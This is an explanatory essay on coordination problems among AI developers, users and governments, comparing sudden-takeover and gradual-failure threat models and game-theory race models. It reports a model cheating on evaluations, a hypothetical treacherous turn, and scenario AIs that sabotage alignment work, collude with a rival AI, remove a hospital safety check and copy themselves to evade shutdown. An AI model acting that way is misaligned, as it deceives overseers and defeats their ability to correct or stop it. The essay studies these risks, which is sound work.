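# Coordination problems among developers, users and governments when AI is modestly more capable than humans

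## What "modestly more capable" means and what a coordination problem is

A coordination problem is a situation in which each party chooses sensibly given what it expects the others to do, but all of them end up with a result they like less than another available one. In overfishing, for example, every crew would do better if all crews caught less, but no crew gains by holding back alone. Similar problems arise around artificial intelligence (AI) because the companies that build it, the people and firms that use it, and the governments that regulate it all respond to what their rivals do. These problems can arise while people still make the main decisions, with AI that does much of their work better than they do but could not defeat or rule them.

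### A floor and a ceiling

Modestly superhuman AI is AI that beats skilled people at many or most intellectual tasks but could not overpower the combined resistance of governments and firms. The lower bound is relative to individuals, such as a good programmer, a tax lawyer or a chemist, while the upper bound is relative to institutions, which have armies, courts, money, control of the electricity supply and AI systems of their own. A system can therefore be far better than any individual and still be well below the upper bound.

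Writers on AI strategy use the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead above the ceiling, one large enough for its holder to impose its will on everyone else. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) adds the condition that the holder could neutralise its opponents' defences with few resources and little risk to itself. A state that could win a world war only by losing its own cities would therefore not qualify. The holder might be a state, a company or an AI system acting on its own behalf.

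Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three camps. Supporters of the "dominance doctrine" think the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain a decisive strategic advantage and keep the AI under control. Supporters of the "extinction doctrine" expect people to lose control of it. Supporters of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work, perhaps nearly all of it, without giving anyone the means to prevail over everyone else. The replacement camp sees modestly superhuman AI as roughly the end point, while the other two camps see it as a stage on the way to something stronger.

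Some researchers think the stage when AI is only modestly more capable than humans will be too short to matter. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that regards advanced AI as an extinction threat. It defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. The institute expects AI with human-level generality to lead there quickly. Part of its evidence is the board game Go, in which programs went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. But Go has fixed rules and an automatic score, so a program can practise against itself without limit, and running a ministry or a supply chain offers nothing similar. The example shows that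 AI can pass through the human range fast where feedback is easy to get, but it is much weaker evidence about the abilities that would let a system defeat governments.

### Where the AI of December 2026 stands

Current systems meet the minimum for "modestly more capable" in several fields. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could hardly produce one sensible line of code four years ago but now write most of the software at the leading AI developers. He reports similar gains in mathematics, physics, biology and law.

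The length of the tasks that AI agents can finish is a more exact measure. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, defines a task's length as the time it takes a human. Its staff pay skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and record how long each task takes. They then run an AI agent on the same tasks and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. The "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the best agents had horizons too long for the test to measure well, and METR attached a warning to every figure above 16 hours.

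The reason is that only 5 of the 228 tasks take a human 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June 2026, was also hard to measure because it cheated. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. METR (2026) separately tested whether agents could recreate a complex program without seeing its source code, and found that they could finish work that would take humans weeks.

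These task lengths somewhat overstate the agents' abilities. The tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score them. METR also compares the agents with a new hire or a freelancer, who lacks an experienced employee's context. When its researchers judged the agents' work as a whole instead of by automatic tests, performance dropped substantially.

Evidence about the ceiling is less direct, since nobody can test whether a system could overpower governments. Evaluators instead test component abilities, such as doing AI research without human help, which could quickly produce much stronger systems. When METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, the model solved some that no public model had solved before. But it misread some nuanced instructions and chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably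 could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but the tasks were too few and too easy to establish an upper limit.

Much of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concerns misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its developer did not intend. The company argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the misalignment it knows of would do little harm, that severe and pervasive misalignment it does not know of is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage in most of the remaining cases. It rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low". The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the previous rating was "very low".

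Three METR researchers reviewed that argument in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. Unlike Anthropic, it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to the safeguards or the training meant to align the models. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was light, and the researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

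If catastrophic risk is low because the models are still too weak, that reassurance lasts only until they become more capable. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Both reviews concern models that existed by July 2026. On this evidence, AI is above the floor in many fields and was below the ceiling last summer, though the second claim is less certain.

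### Three hard cases

The definition of "modestly more capable" should apply to everything that one holder can direct at once, not to a single copy of a system. If one organisation runs a million copies of a system that is only as good as a human expert, the copies might be superhuman together even though none is alone. Amodei has this sort of thing in mind when he writes of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Extra copies help most with work that can be divided. METR's researchers remark that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task. A million copies could read every contract in a country by the evening, but they would still have to wait for a factory to be built or a drug trial to end, and they would all share the same flaws. Ownership also matters. If the copies work for ten thousand competing firms, no one holds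 a decisive strategic advantage, and the case falls within the definition as soon as the copies' speed puts them ahead of the people they replace. If they all work for one holder and improve their own design, they may soon become too capable for the definition to cover.

A system that is superhuman only at hacking falls below the definition's floor, because it beats people at one task instead of many, but it could still exceed the ceiling. Amadori and colleagues list cyberwarfare among the possible routes to a decisive strategic advantage, if it completely disables an opponent's ability to retaliate. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, write that by March 2026 Anthropic had come upon "nation-state-level hacking ability" in its Mythos model. Taken literally, that matches what several states already have, and those states have not conquered one another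 with it. Amodei gave a stronger warning in September, saying that AI could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, which Franzen (2026) reports with some scepticism in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. Such an event would be a disaster for banks, hospitals and power grids, but whether it was decisive would depend on whether armies, and above all nuclear forces, could still act afterwards.

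The last case is a company that is six months ahead of everyone else. How much that lead matters depends on the speed of progress. Amadori and colleagues cite an estimate by METR that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months. At that rate, the leader's systems would handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as its rivals' systems could (2 to the power of 6/7). That is a good commercial advantage, but far from enough to subdue a state. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. If the doubling time also halved, the same lead would let the company's systems handle tasks about 3.3 times as long. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Amadori and colleagues quote, thinks a lead of only months could be decisive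 if progress accelerated fast enough. The leader would still have to turn better AI into weapons or defences before its rivals, or its own government, stepped in.

Outsiders can hardly check how large such a lead is. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive private data and then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove information that could speed up other developers.

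### What makes a problem one of coordination

AI can do harm in ways that have little to do with coordination. An accident is an outcome that the responsible party did not intend, and it could happen to a company with no rivals. For instance, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The natural remedy is better engineering. In misuse, someone gets what they wanted by harming others, as when a criminal uses AI to empty bank accounts. No other outcome would be better for everyone, because the criminal prefers this one. There is also no outcome that everyone would prefer in a plain conflict of interest, such as two firms bidding for a single contract, because whatever one gains the other loses, and talking cannot help both.

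In a coordination problem, the parties could reach an outcome that is better by their own standards, but they miss it because of how each responds to the others. One way to recognise such a problem is to imagine that a single owner took over all the parties and cared equally about their interests. This would solve the fishing crews' problem but would not fix the faulty classifier. Real events often combine coordination problems with other kinds of failure. If a company skips a safety test because a competitor is about to release a product, and an accident follows, the competition is part of the cause.

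Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, has simple models of how such failures happen. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by letting the other down, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had. For example, two shops could both close on Sundays. If one closes, the other gains by opening and taking its customers, and if one opens, the other loses customers by staying closed. So both open, share the trade they would have had in six days and lose their day of rest. Trust does not solve this, because a shopkeeper who is certain that the other will close still gains by opening. Something has to change the rewards, such as a law, a fine or the knowledge that the two will face each other again every week.

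The *stag hunt*, named after hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone, is more hopeful. For example, two neighbours agree to clear a fallen tree at seven on Saturday morning, a job that takes two people. Each would rather help than stay in bed if the other comes, so neither is tempted to cheat. But whoever turns up alone wastes a morning, while staying in bed is pleasant whatever the other does. The plan fails only if one neighbour doubts that the other will come, or doubts that the other trusts them, so a convincing message the night before may be enough.

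In *chicken*, each side wants the other to give way, and both do worst if neither does. For example, when two drivers meet on a single-track lane, one of them has to reverse. A reputation for stubbornness helps, because if one driver seems unable to back down, the other's best choice is to reverse. If both try this, they get stuck or crash. A rule about who yields solves the problem, even if it favours one of them.

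A *commitment problem* arises when both sides want a deal but it fails because one of them will later have reason to break it and cannot bind itself now. Suppose a householder wants a new roof and a builder wants the work. The builder asks for the full price in advance to buy materials, but the householder suspects that the builder, once paid, will move on to the next job. They may fail to sign a contract even if both are honest about their present intentions. They need a way to make the promise hold later, such as a third person who keeps the money until the roof is on.

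The right remedy depends on which model a real rivalry resembles, and the parties may disagree about that. A company that believes it is in a stag hunt will focus on reassuring its rival, which won't help if the rival would race ahead anyway.

### Developers, users and states

Developers are the companies that train the most capable models. They decide what to build, how long to test it, when to release it and what to tell outsiders. They also decide how much to use their own systems to build the next ones, which the public hardly sees. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a critic's complaint that Claude, Anthropic's model, now "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks. Amodei answered that this is ordinary business.

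Users range from a student with a chatbot to a bank that runs thousands of agents. They control which tasks they hand over and how closely they check the results. Each user has little influence alone, but together they determine how much of the economy comes to depend on AI. In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) argues that the poor reliability of today's agents protects against a takeover for now. Skorburg thinks making AI reliable will mostly mean rebuilding human work around it, and considers that rebuilding the greater worry.

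Governments control what developers and users may do. They can require tests, block a release, restrict chip exports and bring in the police or the army. Unlike companies, they can also make treaties. But they can be slow to act. Amodei observes that AI can go from an amusing toy to the full "country of geniuses" in the several years Congress can take to pass a law. Governments are also users, with armed forces and tax offices that want the best systems available, and a government that restrains its own developers has to consider what a foreign government will allow.

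## Gradual failure and sudden takeover compared

People who fear a catastrophe from AI disagree about how it would happen. In a sudden takeover, one AI system, or several acting together, rapidly seizes control. In a gradual failure, many separate decisions add up to serious and lasting harm, or a loss of human influence, without any AI needing to plan a seizure of power. Preventing a sudden takeover depends mostly on what one developer does before it runs a sufficiently capable system. A careful developer can do little alone to prevent a gradual failure, because the harm comes from how developers, users and governments respond to one another.

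### The argument for sudden takeover

Nick Bostrom (2014) gave the argument its best-known form in *Superintelligence*, and Betz (2017) lists its premises in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*. An early superintelligence would have the means to control every resource on Earth, including people. We could infer little about its final goals from its abilities (the "orthogonality thesis"). Whatever those goals were, it would probably share some intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources, with other such systems (the "instrumental convergence thesis"). It would therefore have the means and a reason to take the resources people live on, and it might not care about people.

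Bostrom also explains why this might happen without warning. An AI whose goal is to please its sponsor might work out that the surest method is to turn the sponsor into a "grinning idiot". It goes ahead if it already has a decisive strategic advantage, but otherwise it may hide the idea until nobody can resist. Bostrom calls this a "treacherous turn". A dangerous system would behave as well as a safe one while it was weak, so good test results would be little evidence of safety. Someone who fully accepted the idea could suspect any AI, including today's.

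Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues the case in more detail in *AGI Ruin* (2022). ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) The main steps are these:

1. AI will not stop at the human level, just as Go programs did not.
2. A sufficiently capable system could turn intelligence into physical power without relying on human infrastructure. Yudkowsky's example is a system that designs microscopic machines and gets unwitting people to make the first parts.
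3. Developers have to succeed on the "first critical try". Engineers normally learn from failures, but nobody would survive this one.
4. Many of the dangers stay hidden in weaker systems. A program that cannot yet fool its programmers gives them no practice in catching one that can.
5. Other developers will catch up. Two years after the leader is able to destroy the world, five more will be able to do so.

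Because of the last step, Yudkowsky thinks building a weak, safe AI achieves nothing. In his view, someone would have to use a powerful AI for a "pivotal act" that stops everyone else. His deliberately exaggerated example is destroying all the world's graphics processors. Even if every powerful actor held back, he thinks they would only gain time unless progress in hardware and software stopped everywhere. The takeover argument therefore also involves a coordination problem, because a lasting worldwide halt would defeat the argument, but Yudkowsky does not expect one.

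Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares expanded the case into a book in 2025. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, call it the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom, but they reject it. Kraus (2025) reviews the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* and finds that its case depends on matters still in dispute. For modestly superhuman AI, the most important step in the argument is the one from intelligence to physical power. By definition, such AI cannot take that step, so the argument does not apply until AI grows stronger or the institutions that could resist it grow weaker.

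### Accounts of gradual failure

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, opens *What failure looks like* (2019) by doubting that a malicious system will take its makers by surprise. He describes two other ways things could go wrong, which he calls "going out with a whimper" and "going out with a bang".

The gradual failure scenario starts from a limit of trial and error, which works only for goals that people can measure fairly soon. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try a hundred messages and keep those that work. It cannot find out the same way whether voting for Alice would bring about the society Bob wants. Reducing reported crime is likewise easier than preventing crime. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so it helps people far more with measurable goals than with others. Police forces use it to reduce complaints, and eventually do so by hiding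 their failures and intimidating people who complain. Companies that use it to raise profits end up manipulating their customers and regulators. For some time people notice these problems and choose better measures. But the system grows too complex for them to repair by their own reasoning, and the AI they use for repairs is also optimized for something measurable.

In a gradual failure, no particular day marks the loss of control. People get richer for a while, and well-informed observers disagree about whether things are going well. Some countries may try to stop, but Christiano expects them to fall behind economically and militarily. Gradual failure is therefore partly a coordination problem, since a country willing to slow down with everyone else would lose by doing so alone. Jan Kulveit and colleagues later called this broad kind of process "gradual disempowerment".

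Sudden takeover depends on how training selects AI systems. Developers keep the versions that score well, and a system that sought influence would score well because high scores would gain it more influence. Christiano does not know how often training would produce such systems. Many goals would give a system reason to seek influence, which makes such systems more likely. On the other hand, training changes a system gradually, so it might settle on the right goal before it is capable enough to pretend to have it. If influence-seeking systems do appear, tests for good behaviour will favour those best at passing the tests.

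At first these systems gain influence by being useful, with occasional scandals, such as an automated company running off with the money. Later, society depends on AI so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed at once. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack then sets off a chain of failures, and the influence-seeking systems no longer have any reason to behave well. They need no secret agreement, because the same shock changes all their incentives. In a quieter version, military leaders give an order one day and their automated forces ignore it.

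Christiano's account centres on what training produces, while Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) puts more weight on competition among the companies that use AI. ("Multipolar" means having several powerful actors.) Critch's main story starts with software that helps managers make decisions. It works so well that companies let it run their staff, and those that do not use it fall behind. Highly automated firms in materials, construction and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another, because they negotiate faster than people can. One of these firms develops software that does engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, almost all the firms' human workers have left with generous pensions.

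The firms then switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and regulators can no longer trace their transactions. Even the firms' own boards cannot tell whether the companies serve people or merely keep them content. Courts do not help, because they judge competition cases by whether consumers are worse off, and the firms' goods are very cheap. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the firms' factories, which are well defended. Production gradually uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not.

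Critch retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate too and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the firms, so stricter countries have to loosen theirs. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning that it tends to reach the same result no matter who carries out each step. A harmless example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant, who will arrive even if one wanders off for a minute or someone else takes the lead. Repairing or shutting down a single company would therefore not be enough. Critch wants AI systems that strongly prefer not to push people aside, and less competitive pressure between the firms that run them.

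The story's weak point is that competition alone would not produce its ending. A company whose AI really served its shareholders would also automate and trade at full speed, but it would not use up the water they drink. One possible explanation is that the firms' real objectives differ from their owners' wishes, and Critch does describe those objectives as opaque products of training. The other is that each owner gains from their own firm while all of them share the damage, as with ordinary pollution. That is a coordination problem even if every AI does exactly what its owner wants, but governments have often managed to regulate such problems.

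Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, used to expect something like Christiano's story. He describes a messier one in *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025). AI becomes good enough to transform the economy, and developers can control it well enough to profit from it, but they do not know how to control the superintelligence that arrives six months to three years later. At least three developers are within six months of each other, and their discoveries leak quickly. Small accidents and attempted deceptions are common, but none is bad enough to justify stopping. The armed forces and the companies share control, and neither is sure who is responsible for what.

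Five dangers then become serious at about the same time: a war between states, an attack by someone who misuses AI, a company too powerful for any government to control, a country too powerful for the others to resist, and an AI that nobody controls. At least one of them ends in catastrophe. Everyone acts understandably given the pressure and uncertainty, and blames someone else. Hobbhahn compares the mood to a combination of the Cold War and the start of the First World War.

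This is Hobbhahn's median scenario for a catastrophe, and he thinks that AI could also turn out very well. The account allows so many endings that hardly any event could refute it, but its assumptions are easier to check. He expected AI in 2026 to finish eight-hour machine-learning tasks reliably. METR found that the best agents of 2026 could complete much longer tasks, but only at a 50% success rate. His forecast that AI would replace a top human researcher by 2027 is much bolder.

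| | Sudden takeover | The whimper | The bang | The automated companies | The chaos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | The final blow could take seconds | Years or longer | Years of build-up, then rapid collapse | Years; one or two in the fastest version | Six months to three years |
| Number of actors | One AI, or several acting as one | Most of society | Many AI systems and the institutions that rely on them | Many competing companies | Several developers and governments, perhaps AI too |
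| Does any AI intend harm? | It plans to seize control, usually as a means to something else | No | Some systems seek influence at people's expense | No | Only in one of the five dangers |
| Warning | Little, because the AI hides its aims | Vague unease, with no clear moment | Small failures, perhaps no medium-sized ones | Growing doubts among boards and regulators | Plenty, and most people are worried |
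| Chance to reverse | None | Good at first, then steadily worse | Good until society cannot cope without AI | Good until the factories are essential and well defended | Brief, with each side waiting for the others |
| What would prevent it | Reliable control before the first critical try, or a lasting worldwide halt | Better measures, and people still able to revise them | Ways to detect influence-seeking, and less dependence on AI | Less competitive pressure, and AI that protects human interests | Plans made in advance, and agreements between rivals |

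### What changes in the argument

The gradual accounts do not need several of the takeover argument's premises. No single system or united group has to become strong enough to defeat everyone. AI does not have to build its own industry in secret, since the companies in Critch's account get their factories through ordinary contracts. People also get more than one try, because early failures are survivable. The gradual accounts still assume a milder form of the orthogonality thesis, that capable AI will not automatically aim at what people want.

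The gradual accounts instead require assumptions about society. Institutions must come to depend on AI, and those who hold back must lose out to competitors. People must also fail to agree on a remedy, even though for a long time no AI is strong enough to stop them. Finally, the damage must become permanent.

Permanence is the hardest of these to establish. In the takeover argument it follows directly from extinction, because no one survives to reverse the outcome. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat a permanent loss of human influence as a separate outcome from extinction, and agree that it requires no hostile AI. They describe people handing over important decisions, losing real influence, and then losing every realistic way of regaining it, and they insist that each step needs its own evidence. If a parliament lets AI draft its budgets, the loss is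 not permanent as long as a later parliament can return the work to human economists. The gradual accounts have to explain why a later parliament could not do so, or would not dare to while its rivals kept using AI.

### Cases that mix the two

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, describes a race that leads to an AI takeover. By September 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has an AI, Agent-4, that does research better than any human. OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. Adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their work on alignment, as if the noise had disrupted deliberate sabotage. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover surprisingly often. But the probes give false alarms, and a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

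A committee of company leaders and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Its successor, Agent-5, becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials in Washington. China offers major concessions in return for a pause, and the Americans refuse because they are winning. Later the two countries sign a treaty to replace both national systems with a jointly designed AI. The treaty is actually a bargain between the American and Chinese AIs, at the expense of both populations. In mid-2030 the new system kills almost everyone.

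The killing is sudden, but the scenario puts the last realistic chance of human control about two and a half years earlier, in December 2027. During that time, people voluntarily hand over power, and their trust grows every week that nothing bad happens. Either a safer design or a two-month agreement with the rival might have prevented the disaster. In a second ending, the United States slows down and merges its leading AI projects, which removes the domestic part of the race. People survive, but a small committee controls the future through its control of a superintelligence.

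A story like this can show how one step might lead to another, but not how likely that sequence is, since its writers decided how the committee would vote. They also chose an early date. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median forecasts ranged from 2028 to 2035.

AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), examines the effect of more competition by giving OpenBrain two American rivals that are one month behind. One rival's AI removes a safety check from hospital software, knowing the risk, and four patients die. The company withdraws the product and raises safety's share of its computing power from 4% to 9%, but carries on because OpenBrain's lead is growing. Meanwhile, Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal it and allies with China's leading AI. When the American president orders its shutdown, it spreads copies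 of itself across the internet and offers help to governments that fear American domination.

Having several strong competitors does not protect anyone in this scenario, because the AI exploits the distrust between them. But the scenario also changes the assumption about whether Agent-4 resists shutdown, so it cannot show how much of the damage comes from the additional competition.

Growing dependence on AI can also make a later takeover easy. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people gradually delegating their work to 100 billion AI "employees". Together, the AIs would be far more powerful than humans, and people would have no other way to get the work done. People could not reverse the change, because almost everyone doing anything in the world, most of them AIs, would oppose the reversal.

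As armies, banks and power companies come to run on AI, governments and firms become less able to resist it, which lowers the ceiling on what counts as modestly superhuman AI. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a similar idea as a gap between what AI can do and what people can control, though they warn that there is no common scale for measuring the two. The gap can still widen as people lose the ability to manage without AI, so an AI might gain a decisive strategic advantage without becoming more capable.

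### Objections and replies

Some people who expect a sudden takeover regard gradual failure as only a prelude. If superintelligence arrives two years after modestly superhuman AI, they argue, gradual failure will not have time to unfold, and humanity could handle the earlier stage perfectly and still die at the next one. Christiano partly agrees, writing that the faster progress is, the more closely his expectations resemble the familiar picture of a takeover, with the same problems arising inside one laboratory instead of across the world.

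But the earlier stage affects the later one. It determines how many developers are racing, how much of the army runs on AI, and whether rival governments are speaking to each other. In *AI 2027*, people make the fatal decision while they could still choose otherwise. Some harms could also occur before superintelligence. Critch describes two countries whose systems for monitoring each other's weapons retaliate automatically, so that one malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. A human operator with standing orders to retaliate would not prevent this, because the false alarm would mislead the operator too. The prelude objection is a good reason to prepare for superintelligence, but it does not justify neglecting the period before it, unless that period lasts only a few weeks.

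Optimists object that slow change leaves time to correct mistakes. Engineers who move in small steps are more likely to notice trouble before it becomes a disaster, and governments have time to pass laws. This removes much of the force of Yudkowsky's argument that alignment must succeed on the first critical try. But the risks of small steps can still add up. If a hundred successive AI releases each carried an independent 1% risk of catastrophe, the total risk would be about 63% (1 minus 0.99 to the power of 100). That figure would be too high if lessons from each release made the next one safer.

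Gradual change also lacks an obvious moment to stop and check. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists knew which event to worry about and calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. No single purchase of management software would prompt a similar calculation. Christiano adds that a society that is good at fixing small failures may never have the medium-sized one that would persuade it to act. People may also fail to use the extra time that gradual change gives them. They can see a harm clearly for decades without dealing with it, as they have with climate change, if each country bears the cost of acting but shares the benefit with everyone else.

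A takeover by many AIs would require them to coordinate. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher and co-founder of the automation company Mechanize, thinks this ability will grow gradually, as other abilities do, and will be only modestly above the human level when people hand over control. In that case, power would concentrate slowly and visibly, and people could pull back before it went too far. He expects competing companies to produce AIs with different aims, and sees no reason why even copies of one system should automatically side with each other. He also doubts that a strong alliance of AIs would want a war, which is wasteful and risky, when it could get rich through legal trade. Barnett tentatively put the chance of a catastrophic takeover within 50 years at about 10%.

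There are several replies to Barnett's claim. Copies of a single model share the same training and often the same flaws, so they might act alike without being good at negotiating, as the systems in Christiano's bang do. AIs that expected people to catch up, or a newer model to replace them, would have a reason to attack while they still had the advantage. A system that could rebuild everything after a war might accept destruction that people would consider ruinous. Pulling back would also require rivals to act together, and it is uncertain whether they could. Still, evaluators can test Barnett's claim by measuring whether AI systems from different companies cover for one another, and whether they get better at it with each generation.

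If Barnett is right, gradual failure becomes more important, because a world in which many AIs trade peacefully under human laws closely resembles the starting point of Critch's story. Barnett expects people to do well in that world. They would have less power than the AIs, but they would keep their legal rights and could live comfortably on their investments. This depends on whether the law continues to protect people who can no longer enforce it. Historically, armed groups have often seized the property of unarmed people. Barnett's answer is to bring AIs into the legal system early and give them rights, so that they have something to lose if it collapses.

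## Races between developers

In *AI 2027*, a committee keeps a suspect AI running partly because a rival is only two months behind. A committee could make that choice without any of its members being reckless. When a developer spends extra months on testing, it alone loses customers and sees researchers leave for whoever is ahead, but the added safety benefits everyone, including rivals that took no extra time. Cautious people may also race because they think their own company is the most careful one and that falling behind would leave the most capable AI in worse hands, and the staff of every company can believe this at once.

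*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses an economic model to split the pressure to race into impatience for profits, disregard for the danger a firm imposes on others, and the contest for the prize. A firm without rivals might still be impatient, but it would not be competing for the prize.

### A worked example

Suppose two firms are building similar AI for a prize worth 100, and each can be careful or fast. If both choose the same pace, they split the prize equally. If only one is fast, it gets 80 and the careful firm gets 20. The chance of a catastrophe is 2% if both are careful, 10% if one is fast and 20% if both are fast. A catastrophe destroys the prize, and each firm also loses L, which covers everything else it has at stake, from its other business to the lives of its staff.

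These numbers are invented, but the method is general. A firm's expected payoff is its share of the prize times the chance that nothing goes wrong, minus L times the chance that something does. With L = 100, the results are:

- Both careful: 0.98 × 50 − 0.02 × 100 = 47 each.
- One fast: 0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 100 = 62 for the fast firm, and 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8 for the careful one.
- Both fast: 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 each.

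A firm does better by speeding up whether its rival is careful (62 against 47) or fast (20 against 8). Both firms therefore speed up and get 20 each, although each would get 47 if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, but other values of L or a different pattern of risk produce other games.

| L | Chance of catastrophe with one fast firm | Both careful | Lone fast firm | Lone careful firm | Both fast | Game |
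|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 47 | 62 | 8 | 20 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 250 | 10% | 44 | 47 | −7 | −10 | Chicken |
| 300 | 10% | 43 | 42 | −12 | −20 | Care is best whatever the rival does |
| 150 | 18% | 46 | 38.6 | −10.6 | 10 | Stag hunt |

At L = 250, each firm would like to be the only fast one, but a firm facing a fast rival loses 7 by staying careful and 10 by speeding up. At L = 300, both firms choose care without any agreement. With these chances of catastrophe, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a game of chicken at L = 220, and firms no longer gain by speeding up once L reaches 287.5.

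The stag hunt arises if one fast firm is nearly as dangerous as two. A careful firm with a fast rival then bears almost the full risk and gets little of the prize, so it has reason to speed up too. Yet neither firm wants to be fast if the other is careful. A bigger catastrophe does little to change this, because the game remains a stag hunt for every L from about 104 to 1,180.

Firms base their choices on the danger they perceive. Suppose that in the case with L = 300, both firms think each chance of catastrophe is a tenth of its real size. Each then expects a payoff of 49.3 if both are careful and 43 if both are fast. If only one is fast, they expect it to get 76.2 and the careful firm to get 16.8. This is a prisoner's dilemma again, so both speed up. Their real expected payoff is −20 each, although either would have been careful if it had known the true chances.

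Such low estimates are easy to hold when AI is only modestly superhuman. Its accidents so far have been survivable, and a manager can sincerely think that the next release will be no worse. The manager may be right, in which case the race leaves each firm only slightly worse off (43 instead of 49.3). The race becomes a problem if AI grows more dangerous and the manager doesn't raise the estimate.

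### When a shared danger restrains firms

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about danger using a more elaborate model. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety, which could stand for alignment research or institutions' readiness, improves at a fixed rate that is slower than full speed. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk does not fall as the gap widens.

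Racing is the only stable outcome if the risk is low, and pacing is the only one if it is high. Under pacing, firms that are level stop at the safety threshold and advance no faster than safety does. At intermediate levels of risk, both outcomes are stable, so identical firms facing the same danger may race or hold back depending on what each expects of the other. Faster progress in safety and greater patience both favour pacing, but racing can remain stable even if safety improves almost as fast as the firms can move. Firms in the model care only about their lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms also cared about the harm to society.

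*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the race to AGI as a contest to deploy first, in which a catastrophe would harm winner and loser equally. The potential loss therefore doesn't affect a firm's choice between moving first and moving second, and the paper concludes that firms race however large the catastrophe would be.

In the worked example, this cancellation happens if a rival's haste alone already brings the full 20% chance of catastrophe. The other firm then faces the same expected loss whether it is careful or fast, and speed gains it 24 (0.8 × 50 minus 0.8 × 20) for any value of L. The two papers therefore differ on whether a firm's own restraint makes the world safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model it does, because the danger depends on the leader, and a leader that pauses stops the danger from growing. That is plausible with two firms that can see each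 other's progress, but less so with ten, because each can reason that another firm will build the AI anyway.

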